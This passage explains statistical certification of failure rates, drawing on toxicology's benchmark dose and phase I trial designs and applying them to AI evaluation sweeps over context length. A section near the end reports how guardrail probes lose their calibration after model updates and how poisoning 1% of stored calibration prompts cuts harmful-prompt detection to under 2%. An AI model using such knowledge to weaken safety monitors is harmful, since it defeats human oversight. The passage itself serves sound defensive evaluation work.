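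EPA prefers the benchmark dose to the NOAEL and recommends its lower confidence limit as the starting point for setting exposure limits. It asks researchers always to report the dose for 10% extra risk so that chemicals can be compared. It chose 10% because that is near the smallest increase that most cancer studies in animals can detect. But it says 10% is not a default for setting exposure limits, and researchers have to justify whatever level they choose.

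The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also prefers the benchmark dose. Its current *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) proposes an effect size of 10% extra risk for yes-or-no harms and requires a justification for any other value. It recommends *Bayesian model averaging*, which fits several curves and gives more weight to those that fit better. If the interval is too wide to be useful, it advises against raising the effect size to get a more convenient answer. The NOAEL remains as a last resort.

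### Too few doses to choose a curve

The main objection to the benchmark dose is that it depends on the choice of curve, and a study with few doses can't show which curve is right. Suppose a study has a healthy control group and one dose, 100 milligrams, which harms half of the animals. The curves 1 − exp(−bd) and 1 − exp(−bd²) can both fit these results exactly, and testing more animals at 100 milligrams would not show which is right. The first curve predicts harm to 10% of animals at 15 milligrams, and the second at 39. For harm to 1% of animals, the doses are 1.5 and 12 milligrams, which differ by a factor of about eight.

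Real studies have more doses, but the same difficulty appears at low risks. EPA describes an analysis of lethal inhalation experiments in which the NOAEL was on average 1.6 times the lower limit for a 1% risk with one dose-response curve and 3.6 times the limit with another.

Two researchers with the same data could therefore defend different limits. In *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments*, Wignall, Shapiro and colleagues (2014) wrote that benchmark dose methods had lacked consistency and transparency, and they applied one standard procedure to 880 data sets. Model averaging also gives researchers less freedom to pick a curve. But the curves that More and colleagues average have four parameters each, so a study needs at least four dose groups, including the control, unless the researcher supplies prior information about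 the parameters.

Prior information can make a poor study look precise. More and colleagues tried this on data in which every dose produced about the same response, so the data didn't show where the response began. Without an informative prior, the upper end of the interval was more than 70 times the lower end. Informative priors narrowed the interval, but the researchers warn that a misplaced prior would bias the estimate. Aerts et al. (2026) report in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* that bootstrap intervals for a small, poorly designed study changed a lot with the number of resamples, while Bayesian intervals stayed stable. A stable interval can still be wrong if it rests mostly on its prior.

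EFSA's guidance lists warning signs for such cases, including an upper limit more than 50 times the lower one. More and colleagues concede that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis. The cut-offs are also lenient. In the invented sweep, the logarithmic curve alone gives an upper limit about 7 times the lower one for the length at a 1% failure rate. This would not count as a warning sign, even though the linear curve puts the same length below zero.

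*Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* notes that the NOAEL is still the most common starting point for limits on pesticides, and that an EU regulation requires it.

### Three patients at a time

Phase I trials of cancer drugs look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose that does not cause severe side effects in too many patients. Most of them use the *3+3 design*, which works as follows:

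1. Three patients receive the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a severe side effect, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
3. If one of them does, three more patients receive the same dose. If all three of these tolerate it, the trial moves up.
4. If two or more patients at one dose have severe side effects, the dose is too high and the trial stops moving up.
5. The researchers then bring the number of patients at the dose below up to six. If no more than one of the six has a severe side effect, this is the maximum tolerated dose.

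Let p be the true rate of severe side effects at some dose. The trial moves past it if the first three patients have none, or if one of them does and the next three don't:

P(moving up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³

At a rate of 30%, this is 0.343 + 0.441 · 0.343, or 49%.

| True rate of severe side effects | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
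| 50% | 17% |

So the rule passes a dose with a 30% rate of severe side effects about half the time, and a dose with a 50% rate about one time in six. It also often stops the trial too early. If the first five doses all have a rate of 10%, the trial has a 39% chance of stopping at one of them, and the chance grows with each additional low dose. Even when the trial ends as intended, with one severe side effect in six patients, the Wilson interval for the rate at the chosen dose runs from 3% to 56%.

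### The continual reassessment method

In the 3+3 design, researchers judge each dose by the results at that dose alone. In 1990, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published the *continual reassessment method*, which uses the results of all patients so far. Researchers first choose a target rate of severe side effects, usually between 20% and 33% according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, and guess the rate at each dose. A common version then assumes that the true rate at each dose is the guessed rate raised to the same unknown power, a.

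Suppose the guesses for four doses are 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, and the target is 30%. At a = 1 the guesses are right and the third dose is best. If patients tolerate the drug better than expected, the estimate of a rises. At a = 1.5 the four rates are 3%, 9%, 16% and 30%, so the next patient receives the fourth dose. If patients do worse than expected and a falls to 0.7, the second dose, now at 32%, is closest to the target. After each patient or small group, the researchers update a and choose again, and they can overrule the model's suggestion.

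*Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper about a kidney disease, compares the two methods in 10,000 simulated trials for each of four sets of true rates. The correct dose has a rate of 30%.

| True rates at the four doses | Correct dose, 3+3 | Correct dose, continual reassessment | Dose above 30%, 3+3 | Dose above 30%, continual reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
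| 0%, 30%, 40%, 60% | 34.6% | 62.2% | 15.2% | 26.9% |
| 5%, 5%, 30%, 30% | 46.4% | 72.4% | no such dose | no such dose |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% | 30.5% | 42.4% | no such dose | no such dose |
| 0%, 25%, 30%, 45% | 25.0% | 33.9% | 4.6% | 12.4% |

Continual reassessment finds the correct dose more often in every case. In the first case, the 3+3 design recommends the harmless lowest dose half of the time, as the formula predicts when the second dose has a toxicity rate of 30%. But continual reassessment also recommends an excessively toxic dose more often, in 27% of trials in the first case compared with 15% for the 3+3 design. Much of its advantage comes from recommending higher doses more readily, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to recommend a toxic dose than an ineffective one.

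Simulations in *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* show the same tendency to underestimate. When the true maximum tolerated dose was 150 milligrams per square metre of body surface, the 3+3 design gave an average estimate of 125, and continual reassessment gave 141. The 3+3 design also used more patients, 19.4 compared with 15.5, with slightly more severe side effects.

Continual reassessment can lose its advantage when there are few doses. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley (2019) simulated trials with only three dose levels under six sets of true rates. The 3+3 design chose correctly in 45.7% of trials on average. Continual reassessment ranged from 36.1% to 49.3%, depending on the initial guesses and the number of patients treated at a time. As with the benchmark dose, the assumptions affect the result most when there is little data.

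### Why the old design persisted

Reviews cited in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that 1.6% of phase I trials published from 1991 to 2006 used model-based designs such as continual reassessment, as did 6.4% of those published from 2012 to 2014. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reports that about 10% of cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 used model-based designs, while 74% still used 3+3.

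Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suspect that rules like 3+3 may still be used only because they are easy to explain. Love and colleagues asked 79 clinicians, statisticians and others what prevented the use of alternatives. The most common answers were a lack of training (57%), lead investigators' preference for 3+3 (53%) and too few resources to design a study before it is funded (50%). Many respondents came from a workshop on dose-finding, so training is probably scarcer elsewhere. Some also said that their model-based trials had been slower or larger than a 3+3 trial. Love and colleagues reply that the aim is to choose the dose more accurately, which saves money in the larger trials that follow.

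### What carries over to model sweeps

The most useful idea for a sweep is to fix the tolerated failure rate first and report a lower limit on the context length at which the model reaches it. With few runs, this limit will be short, which is what a cautious user needs. EFSA's advice against changing the effect size afterwards also applies, so an evaluator who finds the limit for a 10% failure rate too short for the product should not switch to 20%.

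Toxicologists have also studied where to place a limited number of observations. A simulation study cited by EPA found that intervals were narrowest when two doses produced responses above the background and one of them was near the chosen effect size. In that case, increasing the sample from 10 to 20 litters per dose brought almost no benefit. In a sweep, most runs after the first pass can likewise use lengths at which the failure rate is close to the tolerated rate. Continual reassessment automatically concentrates observations near the target rate.

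Evaluators have more freedom than doctors, however. Phase I trials start at low doses and use small groups because a mistake may injure someone. A failed run in a secure test environment harms nobody, so an evaluator can start in the middle of the range and test task lengths at which the model usually fails. When a run costs ten dollars, an evaluator also has little reason to copy a cancer trial's sample of six patients and can make a hundred runs instead.

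The larger samples are also necessary because users of a model often tolerate far fewer failures than cancer patients tolerate side effects. Continual reassessment used about 12 patients per trial in the four-dose simulations, which is workable for a target toxicity rate of 30%. But about 12 runs can hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%, even if the checkpoints are chosen adaptively.

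The assumption that a higher dose is always more harmful transfers worst to capability evaluations. Both the benchmark dose and continual reassessment normally rely on it, and it is reasonable for most poisons, though it can fail even for them. In one study that More and colleagues describe, rats on the highest dose of a plant toxin had fewer tumours than those on lower doses, probably because they died too early to develop them. Islam and colleagues produced a similar effect by leaving out attempts that ran out of space, which made one model look reliable on the longest chains.

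A language model's failure rate can also fall again after rising, for reasons nobody has identified, as GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate did. Suppose a model fails 25% of the time at 30,000 tokens but rarely at 40,000 to 60,000. Under continual reassessment, clean runs at 50,000 tokens would count as evidence that 30,000 is even safer, and the evaluator might never test the shorter length. An evaluator should therefore test the whole range before relying on either method.

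## What it would take to certify an operating point

An evaluator who has used a sweep to find a promising context length still has to show that the model fails rarely enough at that length. A certificate that shows this has five parts:

- **Tolerated failure rate.** This depends on the use. An operator who can catch and repair failures may accept 5%, while one who can't may need 0.1%.
- **Confidence.** At 95%, a model whose true rate is above the tolerated one would get a certificate in at most 5% of evaluations.
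- **Population of inputs.** The evaluator draws the test inputs at random from it, for example from a company's English-language contracts.
- **Scoring method.** Someone has to have measured how often it errs.
- **Decision rule.** The evaluator writes down before the first run how many runs to make and how many failures to allow.

If an automated judge overlooks one failure in five, a model that fails 1% of the time appears to fail only 0.8% of the time. The evaluator then has to test against 0.8%, which takes 373 clean runs instead of 299. If the judge instead wrongly flags 2% of good runs, even a perfect model has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 runs without a flag. A person can remove false alarms by rechecking the flagged runs, but finding overlooked failures means rechecking runs the judge passed.

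The decision rule should also cover unclear results. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, set such a rule for a planned test of whether a model recalls early and late parts of a long text equally well. They will report a difference of up to 5 percentage points as equal, one above 15 as unequal, and anything in between as inconclusive. Without a rule like this, an evaluator may be tempted to repeat a failed test. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes a 59-run test 4.8% of the time, but 14% of the time if the evaluator allows three attempts.

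### The number of clean runs

For a certificate with error limit δ, the chance of n clean runs must be at most δ when the failure rate p equals the tolerated rate:

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

This is the exact form of the rule of three.

| Tolerated failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
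| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, and lowering the tolerated rate tenfold takes about ten times as many. Each run needs a different input, because repeating one prompt 59 times can certify the operating point only for that prompt.

A test that allows no failures rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, passes the 59-run test only 55% of the time. Good models pass more often if the test is longer and allows a few failures. The designs in the next table all certify a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

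| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The evaluator has to choose a row of the table before the test. Someone who starts with 59 runs and moves down a row whenever there are too many failures would, by the last row, have certified a model with a true failure rate of 5% about 12% of the time.

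### Choosing among several lengths

These numbers assume that the evaluator picked one context length in advance. An evaluator who tests eight lengths and picks the longest one that passes has eight chances of a lucky pass. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by setting the error limit at 0.05/8 for each length. For a tolerated rate of 1%, this raises the number of clean runs required at each length from 299 to 505, or 4,040 for the whole sweep.

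*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to largely avoid this problem. The method chooses settings for machine learning models, such as the score above which an image classifier reports an object, with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and certifies the setting if the test rejects that hypothesis. Together, the tests must have a probability of at most δ of certifying even one setting whose error rate is above the limit. The user can then choose freely among the certified settings, even by looking at the same data again. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

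One way to run the tests together is *fixed-sequence testing*. For a sweep it works as follows:

1. Before the test, fix the tolerated rate p₀, the error limit δ, the number of runs and the order of the lengths, with the mildest first.
2. At the first length, count the failures and calculate the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true rate were exactly p₀. This is the p-value.
3. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the length and go on to the next.
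4. At the first length with a larger p-value, stop and certify nothing beyond it.

The procedure tests each length at the full 5% error limit, with no correction for the number of lengths. To certify any length whose true failure rate is too high, it must pass the first such length in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument doesn't require the failure rate to rise along the sweep or the results at different lengths to be independent. The evaluator may therefore reuse the same prompts at every length, provided that each length has enough different prompts.

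The original data from the invented sweep are not enough to certify any length at a tolerated rate of 10%. The five clean runs at 10,000 tokens give a p-value of 0.59, so the procedure stops there. The data could only support a very weak certificate, with a tolerated rate of 50%. At that rate, the first two lengths pass with p = 0.03 each, and 30,000 tokens fails with p = 0.19.

Now suppose the evaluator makes 100 new runs at each length:

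| Context length (tokens) | Failures in 100 runs | p-value for a 10% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003 | Certified |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.002 | Certified |
| 30,000 | 4 | 0.024 | Certified |
| 40,000 | 7 | 0.21 | Stop |

The developer can now write "at most 10% failures at 30,000 tokens, with 95% confidence". The evaluator doesn't need to test the four longer lengths, and a good result at 50,000 tokens would not count. With a Bonferroni correction, four failures would be too many and the certificate would end at 20,000 tokens.

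A fixed sequence is fragile because one bad result ends it. With 100 runs per length, a length passes if it has at most four failures. A model with a 3% failure rate at every length passes a given length 82% of the time, but it passes four in a row only 45% of the time. A developer who cares only about 40,000 tokens should put all 400 runs there, which would almost certainly certify this model. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points that share the error limit. An evaluator who suspects trouble at short lengths could start once at 10,000 tokens and once at 50,000, with an error limit of 2.5% for each.

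### Certificates for agents and surgeons

In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used fixed-sequence testing to decide when an agent may shorten its own history. Their agents plan trips, meals or course schedules, and records of failed attempts pile up in the context. A learned rule decides whether to keep, summarize or delete a block of these records. To measure the effect of an edit, the researchers restored the agent to the same state and let it continue three times with the edit and three times without.

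Certification allowed edits to lower the success rate in at most 20% of tasks and to fail to save tokens overall in at most 20%. Each limit had an error probability of 2.5%, for a joint confidence of 95%. On 30 calibration tasks with the model Hunyuan-A13B, the selected rule lowered the success rate in none and failed to save tokens in one, which gave upper confidence bounds of 11.6% and 17.2%. A second task without savings would have raised the second bound to 22%, above the 20% limit. Certifying a 10% limit would have taken at least 36 tasks, even with perfect results.

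If no rule had passed, the agent would have kept its full history. On separate test tasks, the certified rule edited the history at 16 of 37 points, left the success rate unchanged at 92% and saved 2% of the prompt tokens. A similar learned rule without the certification step had the same results. Certification therefore provided evidence that the rule was unlikely to do harm often, but did not improve performance in this case.

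In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) applied the same approach to gallbladder surgery. Before placing the first clip, surgeons should expose the anatomy clearly enough to avoid cutting the bile duct. A model analyzes the video and either confirms that they have done so or prompts them to check again. Three experts rated each video, and the majority rating determined whether the view was sufficient.

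With ordinary calibration, which limits the average rate of false confirmations to 10%, the model falsely confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient test videos, close to the target. But one of the three experts had judged 39 of those videos sufficient, and the model confirmed eight of these disputed videos, or 21%. Xiang and colleagues therefore required a separate certificate for disputed videos, for videos from each larger equipment vendor and country, and for confirmations that came too early. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step, stopping before any of these groups failed its test.

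The certified threshold confirmed only two of the 39 disputed test videos, but the one-sided upper limit is 15.3%, above the 10% allowed. With 39 videos, the upper limit would have fallen below 10% only if there had been no false confirmations. In one vendor's group, the model falsely confirmed five of 36 videos, with an upper limit of 27.0%. The certificate is based on the 700 calibration videos, 135 of them disputed, and the test set was too small to verify it independently for these groups.

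Each group needs its own runs. At the 90% confidence that Xiang and colleagues used, a group needs at least 22 calibration cases for a 10% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. An older data set had only 20 disputed videos, too few to certify that group at either limit.

With the certified threshold, the model also confirmed fewer of the sufficient videos in time, about 10% compared with 35% under ordinary calibration. Seven of its 15 confirmations on the test set were wrong. This doesn't violate the certificate, which limits the share of insufficient videos that the model confirms, not the share of confirmations that are wrong, but a surgeon could easily confuse the two rates.

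### Are the runs too expensive?

Rizwan and colleagues calculate that measuring recall to within 5 percentage points takes 385 trials at each position in the text. With eleven positions and a million tokens per trial, the model would have to process 4.24 billion tokens. They settled for 7 points, which roughly halves the total.

A certificate can be much cheaper than this because its claim is narrower. Certifying a 5% limit at one position takes 59 clean runs, or 59 million tokens. At the $10 per run that AISI paid on average, 59 runs cost about $600 and 299 cost about $3,000. At the $397 per task estimated for GPT-6 Astra, they would cost about $23,000 and $119,000, which many evaluators can't afford. Even the forty runs in the invented sweep would have been enough to certify a 10% limit if they had all been at one length and all been clean.

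A *two-stage design* uses a small sweep to choose a length and then tests only that length on fresh inputs, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. After the 40 runs of the invented sweep, an evaluator might choose 20,000 tokens and make 124 new runs, allowing at most two failures. Certifying a 5% limit would then take 164 runs in total. Testing all eight lengths with a Bonferroni correction would take 792, even with no failures. A test that allows no failures can also stop at the first failure, so a model that fails 10% of the time uses only about ten of the 59 runs on average.

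*Sequential tests* let the evaluator check the results after every run, which ordinary p-values don't allow. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains this limitation and extends Learn then Test to data that arrive one at a time. The solution is to treat the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is too high.

Suppose the tolerated rate is 5% and the evaluator starts with a stake of 1. Each clean run multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair:

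0.95 · (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 · (0.01/0.05) = 1

If the true rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore certify the model as soon as the stake reaches 20.

This takes 73 runs with no failures, 113 with one and 153 with two, compared with 59, 93 and 124 for the fixed designs, but a failure only delays certification. A model with a true failure rate of 1% needs about 122 runs on average and always passes if the evaluator continues long enough, whereas the fixed design with 181 runs rejects it 4% of the time.

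The right size for the bet depends on how good the model is. A model with a failure rate of 3% deserves the certificate but would usually lose this particular bet. With the best bet for each true rate, the approximate average number of runs is:

| True failure rate | Runs to certify a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 120 |
| 3% | 610 |
| 4% | 2,700 |

Models close to the limit thus require most of the runs, and a sequential test automatically gives them more. Other methods save runs by choosing the inputs. *CELEUS* (2026) picks inputs that seem likely to be informative and corrects for the selection, so its intervals remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. The selection can't be too extreme, though, because a rule that almost never picks certain questions forces the evaluator to make smaller bets (*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

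Some limits remain even with an unlimited budget. Skiredj, Skiredj and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Partially Identified Product Targets*, study a quantity that depends on several success rates, which an evaluator can sample at a price, and on a hidden factor that no test reveals. If the hidden factor leaves too much uncertainty, a procedure that keeps its error probability below δ can return an answer at most 2δ of the time, however much data it buys. The same holds exactly at the boundary. (They also find that a pilot stage of fixed size can lead to at least twice the lowest possible cost as the demands on confidence and precision grow.)

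An automated judge can be such a hidden factor. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the judge misses between 0% and 20% of failures. If the judge flags 0.9% of runs, the true failure rate may be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, and more runs can't show whether it is below 1%. The money for those runs would be better spent on measuring how often the judge misses failures.

### Prior knowledge instead of runs

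Developers often know a great deal about a model before the test and can put that knowledge into a Bayesian prior. Suppose the evaluator's belief about the failure rate follows the distribution Beta(1, b). The probability that the rate is below 1% after n clean runs is

1 − 0.99^(b + n)

The prior therefore counts as much as b clean runs. With a uniform prior, b is 1 and the evaluator needs 298 clean runs for a probability of 95%, one fewer than without a prior. Reaching 95% with five clean runs requires a b of 294. But an evaluator with that prior would be 94.8% sure before the first run, and the five runs would raise this to 95.0%. The certificate would rest almost entirely on the prior and convince only readers who share it.

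Prior knowledge can still be useful. If the 294 virtual runs stand for real runs on a very similar system, the evaluator can publish the real runs and argue that the systems are alike, but that argument needs its own evidence.

Safety engineers faced an extreme form of this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that the available methods usually can't demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that some systems require, and that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough. They recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the discussion began with requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Even with a thousand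 copies running in parallel, it would take more than three centuries.

A common suggestion is to combine two imperfect safeguards. If a model fails on 1% of inputs and a monitor misses 1% of failures, only one input in 10,000 should lead to an unnoticed failure, provided the monitor does as well on the inputs that make the model fail as it did in its own test. If both struggle with the same unusual documents, the combined rate could be close to 1%. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 by testing the combination directly, without that assumption, takes about 30,000 runs with no unnoticed failures.

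### When the model changes

A prior based on a good result for the previous version of the same model can be badly wrong, even though it is the most tempting one to use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows this for a *guardrail probe*, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

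In ten of the 18 combinations of an update and a data set tested, the share of harmless prompts flagged by the probe at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one combination, which compared two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share fell by more than half, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also dropped, from 74% to 37%.

A developer who checked only how well the probe ranks prompts would have noticed nothing. The usual measure of ranking, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by less than 0.006 in every combination. An update can shift all scores in the same direction, which preserves the ranking but moves many prompts across a fixed threshold.

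The problem was far more common in the first half of the study, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, than in the second half, which mostly compared successive versions of instruction-tuned models. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update, because the two halves also used different data and input formats.

The developer can reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model, which requires no new labels. In the first half of the study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. However, it meets a 1% target only on average. If the new threshold flags ten of 1,000 stored prompts, the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. To certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the developer would have to set the threshold high enough that it flags at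 most four of the 1,000.

The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A certificate for a context length should name the exact version of the model. If the evaluator stores the test inputs and scoring code, certifying the next version only requires new runs, provided nobody has used the inputs for training in the meantime.

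### Inputs outside the tested population

All the formulas assume that future inputs come from the same population as the test inputs. Suppose a share s of the inputs in actual use belongs to a kind that the evaluator never tested. If the certified limit for the tested kind is p, the failure rate over all inputs can be as high as

(1 − s) · p + s

because the model might fail on every untested input. With a certified limit of 1% and 5% untested inputs, the failure rate could be as high as 5.95%. Unlimited runs on the tested kind would at best reduce p to zero and leave 5%.

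A certificate doesn't automatically extend to untested inputs. The type and position of the filler mattered in *When Refusals Fail*, so a certificate for 30,000 tokens of contracts doesn't cover 30,000 tokens of program code. It covers 25,000 tokens of contracts, an untested length, only if the failure rate is no higher between the tested lengths than at them. Chen and colleagues certified a rule for tasks on which the agent had succeeded with its full history. They measured one edit at a time, so their certificate doesn't cover an agent that edits its history repeatedly. Xiang and colleagues state that no exact guarantee covers their deployed system, partly because videos from the same hospital resemble one another and partly because disputed videos were less common in the test set than in the calibration set.

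Malicious users are a harder case because they search for inputs that make the model fail, so a limit certified on random inputs doesn't apply to them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests for whether failure modes exist, which remain valid when the auditor chooses each input based on earlier results. A failure found this way is evidence against the model, but an audit that finds none can't establish a limit on the failure rate for attacks the auditor didn't think of.

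An operator can make s smaller by restricting what the model accepts. For example, a system certified for English contracts of up to 30,000 tokens can send longer documents and those in other languages to a person. Length and language are easy to check automatically, but unusual kinds of contract are harder to detect, so the operator also has to compare a random sample of real inputs with the test set from time to time. If a sample of 59 inputs contains only tested kinds, the operator can say with 95% confidence that s is below 5%.
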